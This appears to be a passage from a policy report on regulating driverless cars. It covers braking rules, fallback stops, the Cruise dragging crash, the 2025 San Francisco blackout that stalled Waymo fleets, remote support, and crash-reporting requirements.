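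Testers would measure stopping distance from the moment the ADS sends the brake command, which is equivalent to measuring it from the moment a human driver presses the pedal. Neither measurement includes the time taken to decide to brake, so a regulator needs a separate test of the whole delay from sensing to braking.

The proposal would also make the brake warning light visible from every seat. That is of little use in an empty car, and passengers without controls can't do much about a brake fault. A UN amendment for heavy vehicles deals with the problem better. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2026) says the vehicle must send brake warnings and detected faults to the ADS before anyone can activate it. The amendment also covers independent energy reserves for the brakes.

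NHTSA extended the comment period on its proposal to 26 August 2026. The Brake Report (2026) counted 61 comments when it reported the extension. The agency had apparently not issued a final rule by late 2026. Until it does, companies that want to sell rides in cars without a pedal need an exemption.

The matching UN amendment for cars sets requirements for secondary and parking brakes on vehicles with an ADS, as well as tests for vehicles without manual controls. It also lets makers disable the brake controls while the ADS is driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A person sitting at the brake pedal might therefore be unable to use it. The Council of the EU listed the car and heavy-vehicle amendments among the votes for June 2026. Both were probably among the 92 that passed. If so, they should take effect in early 2027 unless too many countries object.

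### What a regulator can ask for

A June 2026 change to draft Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers how manufacturers describe an automated driving system's response to failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the description can include fallback, redundancy, using different types of system, or removing some automated functions. A regulator can ask for more detail. For each serious fault, the company should give the fault-tolerant time interval and the measured times for detection, takeover and recovery. It should also list everything the main computer and its backup share, including power, cooling, software and updates.

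The assessor should ask for the longest delays as well as the average, because at ten camera frames per second, a delay that affects one frame in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes. Suppose the safety case allows 0.4 seconds between detecting a pedestrian and braking, and the car normally takes 0.3. The assessor can have engineers add delay in steps of 20 milliseconds to see whether the car slows down or stops before the total reaches 0.4 seconds.

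Engineers can also run fairly crude tests, such as cutting power to the main computer halfway round a bend, stopping the perception program as a dummy pedestrian steps out, heating the computer until it slows down, or disabling one brake circuit. They should repeat a sample of these tests after each major software update, because new software may use more of the processor and leave less time to spare.

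An assessor observing from outside can see that the car stopped safely, but not whether only one of its computers was still working. Data corruption that the computers don't detect may leave nothing in the logs. Two suppliers' programs may also share third-party code, which the assessor can't discover without seeing what each program contains.

A regulator cannot confirm a failure rate of once in 100 million hours by testing. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 30 years for a fleet that drives 10 million hours a year. The regulator has to rely on the company's calculation, but it can compare the predicted rates of more frequent events with what happens on the road. If the company predicted one main-computer failure every 10,000 hours and the fleet has one every 2,000, the regulator has good reason to doubt the company's figures for rarer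 failures too.

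## How an empty car should stop when it cannot go on

A failed computer, a blinded sensor or a leaking brake circuit can prevent a driverless car from finishing its trip. Its fallback system then has to find somewhere to stop, get there with whatever still works, and leave the car as safe as possible until someone deals with it.

### From the trigger to the restart

A British paper of September 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lists triggers for a fallback: collisions, faults, leaving the operational design domain (ODD), a person's failure to take over when asked, and remote termination. In remote termination, somebody outside the car disables the automated driving system (ADS) until they lift the order.

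The car next chooses a stopping place based on what it can still do. It can change lanes with one weak brake circuit, but it can't do so safely if its sensors don't cover the sides. The car then signals, slows down and steers there. If something else fails on the way, it may have to choose again.

Once the car has stopped, it applies the parking brake so that it won't roll if the power fails, and turns on its hazard lights to warn other drivers. With no one on board, it can't set out a warning triangle on the road behind it, as a human driver could. Remote staff may then send the car guidance or send a crew to collect it.

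After stopping, a car should drive again without human help only if it can identify what went wrong and confirm that the cause has gone. If low sun blinded a camera, the car can reasonably carry on after sunset. But if a loose connector cut the camera off, the picture may come back by itself and then vanish again at motorway speed.

*Minimal Risk Events (MRX) for Automated Vehicles*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, treats the trigger, the manoeuvre and the stopped state as parts of one event. This is sensible because a shoulder is a good place to stop only if the car can reach it safely.

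An international standard, ISO 23793-1, covers less of the sequence. It begins at the start of the manoeuvre, so it doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop (ISO, 2024). Its test procedures deal with only the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, so a company could pass both tests without showing that its car can reach a shoulder. On a bend, the two manoeuvres can end far apart. A car that takes 105 metres to stop in a straight line, on a road that curves gently with a radius of one kilometre, ends up about 5.5 metres to the side of where it would be if it had followed its lane, which is more than a lane and a half away.

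### Four places to stop

In a 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith recalls proposing a hierarchy of stopping places. It included an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a car park and the front of a hospital emergency department. The hospital is the best choice only if a passenger is ill, so one fixed ranking can't suit every trip.

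Draft UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs gives four examples of where a fallback might end. They require increasingly more of the car.

| Stopping place | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake, and steer if the road bends | Vehicles behind may hit it |
| On the shoulder | See beside and behind itself, change lanes and steer accurately | Something may already be on the shoulder, and traffic passes close by |
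| Off the motorway at the next exit | Keep driving for minutes and handle the slip road | Another part may fail at speed |
| In a parking place | Handle junctions and pedestrians, and find a free space | The car drives longest with a fault, partly among people on foot |

Shoulders also vary in width, and bridges and tunnels often have none. A car 1.9 metres wide has 1.1 metres to spare on a 3-metre shoulder but only 10 centimetres on a 2-metre one, where its mirrors may stick out into traffic.

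### One motorway and four faults

Suppose an empty car is travelling at 29 metres per second (104 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. The road has a wide shoulder, the next exit is 2 kilometres ahead, and a car park is a few minutes beyond it. A recovery truck would take 30 minutes to arrive.

If one camera fails and other sensors cover the same view, the car should probably leave the motorway rather than stop on the shoulder. Suppose the drive to a car park takes six minutes and the remaining sensors have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in an hour. The chance that they fail on the way is then one in 100,000. If a car standing on the shoulder for 30 minutes has a one-in-5,000 chance of being hit, driving on is much safer, even if half of these sensor failures caused a crash.

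Suppose instead that the main power supply fails and the backup battery holds 10 watt-hours. If the car draws 500 watts, it has 72 seconds of power. At full speed it would take 69 seconds to reach the exit, which leaves too little time to slow down and stop, so the car should head for the shoulder straight away.

The choice changes again if the car has also lost its view of the lane between it and the shoulder. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use that lane at 29 metres per second, they are about 70 metres apart on average. Two cars that are each 4.5 metres long overlap if their centres are less than 4.5 metres apart, so another car is alongside if its centre is anywhere in a 9-metre stretch. The chance of that when the car moves over is about 9 in 70, or 13%. Some of those drivers would swerve or brake in time, but stopping in its own lane is still likely to be safer if the chance of being hit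 there is, say, 1%.

At three in the morning, with traffic at 200 vehicles an hour, the chance of hitting another car while moving over falls to under 2%. Moving over and stopping in the lane then carry similar risks, and the better choice depends on how visible the stopped car is.

Finally, both power supplies may fail. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that the car stop in its path, because the ADS can no longer function and a car left to roll might hit something before it stops. The brakes must therefore come on without power from either supply, and an assessor should check that they do.

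A company's safety case should therefore include the rule the car uses to choose how to stop, and the estimates behind that rule. Stating that the car "pulls over when safe" isn't enough, because in the difficult cases the car can't tell whether pulling over is safe.

### What the UN rules require and leave open

According to the draft guidance, the UN rules specify when an ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition (MRC), but not how the car should get there or where it should end up. A stop in a live lane and a stop in a parking place can both qualify. The drafters were right not to name a single place, because the best choice varies so much with the fault. But an authority still has to judge whether a particular stop was a poor choice, and the rules give it little basis for doing so.

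An ADS must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. According to a British explanation of that rule on GlobalAutoRegs, normal interaction is allowed, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn. These examples come from ordinary driving, so they don't help much in deciding when a broken-down car has become an unreasonable obstruction.

An annex table lists a figure of 4 metres per second squared beside the words "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". One summary on GlobalAutoRegs calls it a deceleration threshold and another mentions deceleration limits, but neither establishes a general cap on how hard a car may brake during a fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same figure as a target maximum for braking during such a stop, with exceptions.

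A ceiling like that on braking protects the people behind. Suppose a driver follows the car one second behind at 29 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver stops in time if the car slows at 4 metres per second squared, but hits it if the car brakes at 7. An absolute ceiling would be dangerous when a pedestrian is in front, though, because from that speed the car needs 105 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared and only 60 at 7.

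The United Kingdom's September paper, which experts had at their October session, lists the questions that are still unsettled: how to define a minimal risk condition (MRC), how to assess its risk, whether to deactivate the automated driving system (ADS) feature afterwards, and what the company must then record and report. Deactivating the feature prevents the car from driving away unexpectedly, but the system may also stop detecting people around the car and be unable to move it when a fire engine needs to get past.

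According to GlobalAutoRegs, another British paper, from October, found that the rules do not cover reactivation after a fault clears. It also found no requirement to record a remote termination. Until the rules cover both, an authority should ask each company after which faults its cars can restart by themselves, and who approves a restart after any other fault.

According to an April 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs, experts also removed one draft explanation of fallback because they had not fully explored how the rules' two classes of ADS feature would differ and did not want to speculate.

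That month, SAE said in its paper on GlobalAutoRegs that the text does not require a company to report when a car reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. The text also does not define an unsafe place. A company has to report certain failures to reach an MRC, but a robotaxi that stops in the fast lane at night is not covered by that requirement because it has reached an MRC.

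Under SAE's interpretation, a regulator might not be able to distinguish a good fleet from a bad one. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 fallback stops a month, but one makes 20 of them in live lanes and the other makes 400. If nobody hits the stopped cars, both companies could have nothing to report under this heading. A regulator could tell the fleets apart by asking for the location and duration of every fallback stop, and for any hard braking or swerving by nearby vehicles. It could compare the locations itself without first defining an unsafe place.

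### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of one of them. Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the human driver hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

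The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped. Its software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so the car began to pull over towards the outermost lane. The woman was still pinned underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car kept moving because of three errors: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Clearing the lane may be reasonable after a real side impact, because it protects everyone from a second crash, but it was extremely dangerous with a person under the car.

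Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the crash from two documents that Cruise had made public: an 86-page analysis by Exponent and a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise's staff knew and told the authorities. Cruise commissioned both, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so outsiders cannot check all of its reasoning.

Cruise had evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. Its safety team and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, and one of them photographed a trail of blood on the street, Insurance Journal reports. Yet in early communications with some regulators, the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024).

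In meetings with regulators and other officials, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the car moving forward again. Its staff did not mention the movement aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

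That conclusion deserves some caution. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors'. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later 30-day report to NHTSA. For a regulator, Cruise's intentions mattered less than the effect of its silence. An official who saw only the first stop would have thought the fallback had worked, and every other Cruise car would have kept the same fault.

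On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. On 7 November, Cruise filed a recall of its software, which the company said might make a car pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary. NHTSA quotes this description of the defect in a paper on its wider inquiry into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians.

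Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) also lists five state and federal bodies that were investigating, including the US Department of Justice. In January 2024, Cruise offered to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, according to its filing with the commission (Cruise, 2024).

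The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. The commission imposed $112,500, NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. The permit suspensions did far more damage because they stopped the service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Staying put after a collision

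A rule in the draft of GTR 26 would have forbidden Cruise's manoeuvre. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes it as requiring a car to stay stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. Cruise's car misidentified the kind of collision it had had. A rule for all collisions has a practical advantage over one for serious collisions, since the car doesn't have to make that judgement.

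The Alliance objects that the rule appears to assume such agents will be nearby and arrive immediately, but response times in the United States vary widely. The objection is reasonable, because a car on a remote motorway might block a lane for an hour after a minor scrape, and a car on a railway crossing ought to move even if no police officer has arrived.

But a slow emergency response doesn't make it safer to drive over someone. If dragging a person would be 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane, the car should stay where it is unless the probability that nobody is underneath is at least 99.9%. Few cars could establish that with roof sensors that point outwards. The sensible exceptions are when staying put is likely to kill someone, as on the railway crossing, and when a person has looked under the car and found nobody.

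Police officers and firefighters also need a way to give the car instructions. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, these instructions may include stopping after a collision or moving out of the way. They may be given through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. A manufacturer could meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car. In the United States, NHTSA lists post-crash behaviour as a possible chapter of its voluntary guidance.

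### Tests that could have caught the Cruise fault

A regulator should test what a car does after it hits something, since many collision tests end at the moment of impact. Testers could throw a soft dummy into the car's path from the next lane and leave the car running for several minutes after the impact. They should vary the speed, the angle and the part of the car that makes contact. The car passes if it stops and stays stopped. Testers should also roll a shopping trolley into its side to check whether the software distinguishes the two collisions and what the car does if it doesn't.

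Another set of tests should start with the car stationary and a dummy close to it, perhaps fully underneath, beside a rear wheel, or with only its legs showing. Testers then trigger everything that could make the car move, including a pull-over, a software restart, a fault that clears by itself and a remote assistant's mistaken message that the road is clear. Zoox issued a recall in May 2025 because its cars could lose track of a person lying beside them and drive off, which suggests this problem was not unique to Cruise.

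Regulators should also test several faults together. The three errors that Exponent found are unlikely to be independent, because a single impact can knock a sensor out of alignment, hide a person from the cameras and disturb the car's estimate of its own position. Engineers should inject all three errors at the moment of impact and check that the car still remains stationary.

Testers can also check how the car handles faults that arrive one after another. For example, they can disable a camera so that the car heads for the shoulder, then cut its main power when it is halfway into the next lane. Stopping there would block two lanes, but continuing would depend on the car's last source of power. The company should have decided in advance which is safer, and the car should do the same thing each time the test is repeated.

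Draft UN guidance encourages manufacturers to explain which fallback scenarios they tested and why they tested that many. Experts removed the guidance's references to statistical methods for setting sample sizes, so an assessor has to work out separately how many runs are enough.

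## Remote staff, emergency crews and failures that stop many cars at once

A driverless car that has stopped safely may still be blocking a bus or a fire engine, so companies employ remote staff to deal with the problem. This works when one car is stuck, but it can fail when hundreds of cars get stuck for the same reason and all need help from the same few people.

### Four kinds of remote support

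An October 2026 British paper, available on GlobalAutoRegs, divides remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. A poor connection affects each differently.

| Category | What the remote person does | If the connection is slow | If the connection is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Disables the automated driving system (ADS) until someone lifts the order | The car drives on for a little longer | The order never arrives, so the car keeps driving |
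| Fleet management | Watches the cars without driving them | Positions and warnings arrive late | Staff can't tell which cars need help |
| Assistance | Sends information or advice while the ADS drives | The car waits, and the advice may be out of date | The car has to decide alone or stay where it is |
| Driving | Steers and brakes from elsewhere | The person brakes late | Nobody is driving unless the ADS takes over |

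Of the jobs remote staff do, driving needs the best connection. Suppose a remote driver takes one second to react, and the video and the brake command together take another 0.3 seconds to travel. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can go no faster than about 36 km/h and still stop within 20 metres. With the same person at the wheel, it could do 40 km/h. If the connection drops at 36 km/h, the car covers ten metres every second with nobody in control, so it has to detect the loss quickly and stop by itself.

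Remote assistance is less sensitive to delay, because the ADS still monitors the road and can brake for a cyclist whatever the assistant advises. But an assistant who sees an empty junction and tells the car to go may be looking at a picture several seconds old, so the car should check the junction again before it moves and discard any answer older than a set limit.

Termination can stop a misbehaving fleet only if the network is working, and stopping 500 cars at once leaves all of them to be dealt with.

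The British paper suggests that the UN group might write requirements for how an ADS performs when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. Until the group does, an assessor can treat remote assistance as another part that may fail, and ask the company for the same evidence as for a camera or a computer.

### Why a whole fleet can stop at once

Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 is stuck for a thousandth of the time it spends on the road. With the whole fleet on the road, an average of 0.5 cars are stuck at any moment, and if the causes are unrelated, ten cars will practically never be stuck at the same time. A company could reasonably hire enough staff to help five cars at once. But if the failures have a shared cause, this calculation, like the one for paired sensors, badly underestimates the chance that many will happen at once.

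A power cut puts out traffic lights and can also shut down mobile phone masts and the depots where the cars charge. A network failure cuts off every car in the area from remote staff. A fault in the company's cloud computers, which assign trips, can leave cars without a destination. A bad software update can give every car the same fault overnight, which is a good reason to install updates on a small part of the fleet first. Fault-free cars can also stop together if they all meet a situation in which the software requests a person's confirmation.

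A rule that protects one car can also stop many at once. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires each driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the car or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. If the radio connection to the supervisor fails, the car must enter a minimal risk condition. That is sensible for a single car with a broken aerial, but a network failure across Munich would require every driverless car in the city to stop at about the same time.

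Suppose 500 cars request help at once, each request takes one minute to answer, and 20 staff are on duty. The staff can answer 20 cars a minute, so the last car waits 25 minutes. It may then reach another dark traffic light and need help again. If each car drives for four minutes between requests, the queue never clears. Every car is stopped for about 21 minutes out of 25, so about 420 of the 500 are stopped at any moment.

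Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 340 cars stopped. But if the cars could drive for 30 minutes between questions, the original 20 people could keep up. Reducing the number of questions helps much more than hiring, especially if one answer can cover every car in a district.

The order in which remote staff help cars also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If they answer the longest-waiting car instead, they may spend a minute on one that is still blocked. Smith points out that choosing the right order is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

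### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). The outage affected nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights.

Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. The cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next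 day except where the power was still off.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

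The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way. At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found one blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in. This happened hours before the queue for remote assistance built up, so the queue can't explain every stoppage. Just after 5 pm, a disabled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes on its way to a call. Half an hour later, another car blocked a crew on its way to a building fire, although dispatchers had already told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

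Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. According to SFMTA, five calls in June 2025 had also gotten no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The hotline's poor response therefore can't be blamed entirely on a once-in-a-decade blackout.

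### How bad was it?

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, or about two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops rather than cars.

Waymo says over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars by the County Transportation Authority's count. The 96% figure is weak reassurance, because a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving off counts the same as one that waited two minutes. Most of the stops would also fall outside California's new immobilisation reports, which cover only cars that a person had to retrieve or drive.

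Waymo objects that the total overstates its effect on traffic. It says some stops, such as waits at a congested merge, were unrelated to dark signals, and some of the cars that people retrieved were parked out of the way. Both points are fair, and the city admits that it can't separate the harm done by stranded cars from the harm done by the blackout. But the city thinks its count is far too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

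Knowing how long each car stopped, and where, would settle much of this. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the totals three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, it still would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can redo the queue calculation with real numbers.

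### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the requests had caused no such trouble in smaller outages. A safeguard that works for 50 cars can overwhelm the staff of a fleet of 800, even if the software stays the same.

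Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark lights and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

Marking a region as blacked out is the right kind of fix because it reduces the number of requests cars send to remote staff. But the mark has to reach the cars over a mobile network, which may fail in the same power cut. It also covers only blackouts. San Francisco is likely to have earthquakes too, and cars might then request help with rubble, fallen cables and closed bridges all at once.

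Fewer checks may also mean more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that a car crossing dark junctions without help makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 crossings, and that a remote check would prevent nine in ten of these errors. Over 7,000 crossings, there would be one or two dangerous errors without the check, and probably none with it. A regulator should therefore ask how the company showed that its cars can cross dark junctions safely on their own.

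### The regulators' response

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet, to make companies test them with city agencies, and to give local authorities the number, length and location of stops.

The Public Utilities Commission has done much less so far. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders when its service breaks down. On 14 August, they approved the company's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that Waymo cars might block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the December blackout as an example. Staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars can operate safely on public roads, and that their review covered only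 whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements.

That may be correct in law, but the Commission was reviewing descriptions of what Waymo would do in a crisis, which are weaker evidence than a test. In September, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new rules on exemptions, airports, vehicles without manual controls, reinstating permits and disclosing operating areas. The proposed rules do not cover stoppages or emergency plans. The Commission could vote on the proposal on 8 October at the earliest, and the wider proceeding remains open.

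### California's rules for emergency crews and remote staff

The DMV's April 2026 regulations address the problem more directly. Much of what they require for emergency crews comes from a 2024 state law, so it is not a response to the blackout.

Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. The people who answer must know the situation of the car in question. The 30-second limit also applies to the two-way voice link that a firefighter beside the car can use, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

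A company should be able to meet this limit even in a crisis. The 31 calls in December came over about five hours, or roughly one every ten minutes, so three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in assistance requests, which suggests that its hotline depended on the same overloaded staff who handled those requests. An assessor should check that the two teams are separate. Even after a call is answered, the car may still block the road, so an ambulance crew also needs to know how long it will take to clear.

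Local emergency officials can now send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars may not enter the area, those already inside must leave, and companies that violate these rules may lose some or all of their permission to operate. A company has two minutes from receiving the order to send its fleet the instruction to leave. The regulations' definition of an "avoidance area" likewise requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet". The California DMV adopted this wording to match the 2024 law after companies and others complained that the draft went further.

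In December, dispatchers sent such messages about the building fire at 5:32 and 5:37 pm. At 5:43 they were calling Waymo about a car that fully blocked the street, and at 5:53 one of them was still on hold. A car waiting for remote help can't leave when ordered to. The DMV would learn more by recording when the last car left the area than by checking when the company sent its instruction.

Companies must also give emergency crews a plan that explains how to recognise, approach, immobilise and move each type of car. Crews need this information, but relying on them to move cars shouldn't become the normal way to clear a street. At the March hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

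Remote staff need training and a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Both assistants and drivers must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. The DMV told the committee that it accepts foreign licences, so companies can employ remote staff abroad. That saves money, but those staff depend on a longer connection and may have to judge junctions in a city where they have never driven.

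Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the regulations set no such limit for remote drivers of cars. This difference is hard to justify, because tired people react slowly whatever the vehicle weighs. These qualifications also don't determine how many people must be on duty. Even 20 excellent assistants would have taken 25 minutes to answer 500 cars.

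### Planning for recovery

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is only a candidate amendment in a work programme that runs to 2028. The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. The division matters in a fleet-level failure because the manufacturer may be the only one able to withdraw a faulty update, while the operator has the staff and recovery trucks.

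A useful plan would state what triggers it, who can halt the fleet without asking permission, and how the company would reach its cars if the usual network failed. It should also provide enough people to retrieve the cars. If ten crews have 63 cars to retrieve and each car takes a crew 45 minutes, clearing them all takes more than five hours. With 30 crews, it takes two and a quarter hours.

The plan should also cover the restart. If the company releases every car at once before it has fixed the cause, the same queue will form again. On 20 December, Waymo brought its cars back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion, and a company can return cars to the road in the same way.

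### Rehearsing a fleet-wide failure

San Francisco wants companies to take part in exercises on the road and in tabletop exercises, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. Tabletop exercises are cheap and show whether everyone knows whom to call, but not whether the staff can keep up.

To find that out, a company could replay the requests from 20 December, scaled up to its present fleet, to the staff on an ordinary shift while dispatchers call the hotline. This test would disturb nobody because the cars are simulated. The company could then disconnect 50 real, empty cars on quiet streets at night and record where they stop and how long it takes to recover them. To rehearse a bad update, it could install a harmless fault on a few cars at a depot and measure how long it takes to detect and remove the fault.

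Staff shouldn't know the date of a rehearsal in advance. The blackout came on the Saturday before Christmas, and rehearsing with a full team on a Tuesday morning would be an easier test.

The regulator should set the pass marks beforehand. The ones below are only suggestions, apart from the 30 seconds, which California already requires.

| What to measure | San Francisco, December 2025 | Possible pass mark |
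|---|---|---|
| From the surge in requests to the suspension of new trips | About 55 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Longest wait on the emergency hotline | Most of a 53-minute call | 30 seconds |
| Longest delay to an emergency vehicle | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Until no stranded car is in a traffic lane | Not published | 1 hour |

A company could meet the last two by letting its cars push through junctions, so the regulator should also count near misses and fail any rehearsal in which the cars cleared the streets by driving dangerously.

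Passing the rehearsal counts only for a fleet of the size tested. If 20 people had to answer requests from 800 cars, at a minute each, the last car would wait 40 minutes, and with 1,200 cars it would wait an hour. A company that passes with 800 cars should therefore have to repeat the rehearsal before it runs 1,200.

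## Collecting crash and failure data from the fleet

Regulators need data from cars in service to find failures that planned tests don't cover. Companies hold almost all of this data, so the reporting rules determine which events regulators learn about and how soon.

### Four sets of reporting rules

In the United States, companies report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It binds only the companies NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). California added its own reporting requirements in April 2026. The EU's 2022 regulation and UN Regulation No. 185 rely on in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR), in which a company monitors its fleet and reports specified events, called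 "occurrences", to the authorities.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Miles driven | What the public can see | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 2025 order | Crashes | 5 days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | Not requested | Most of each report, though companies may ask to keep three items secret | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million |
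| California, 2026 | Crashes, immobilised cars, some system failures, hard braking during testing, police notices | For police notices, 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Yes | Researchers have used earlier crash reports | Limits on fleet size, area or hours, or loss of the permit |
| EU, 2022 text | Serious collisions, failures to reach a safe stop, driving outside the ODD, new hazards and others | At once for serious collisions, one month for some other events, plus a yearly report | Yearly figures per hour or kilometre | No duty to publish, but authorities share reports with one another | Left to national law |
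| UN Regulation 185 | "Critical" and "significant" occurrences | None until the rules take effect, expected in January 2027 | Some units still undefined | Confidentiality rules under discussion | Left to national law |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand information from companies and makes it a crime to withhold information relevant to safety. It leaves detailed reporting duties to later regulations.

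A crash count is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the fleet drove. Twenty crashes in a month would be alarming for a fleet that drove 500,000 miles, but much less so for one that drove 10 million. NHTSA's crash reports don't include fleet mileage, so the agency has to get it from another source.

A company that hid 100 crashes could reach NHTSA's maximum fine in 50 days, but Cruise's fine for incomplete reports was only about 1% of that maximum. Before the 2025 order, companies also had to file a report every month even if they had no crashes. NHTSA dropped that requirement to reduce paperwork, so a company with no crashes now looks the same as one that fails to report them.

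California has a similar weakness. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can leave a notice with the registration papers in the car, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that officers don't have to send the DMV a copy. The department may therefore never learn of a notice that the company doesn't pass on. The notice carries no set penalty.

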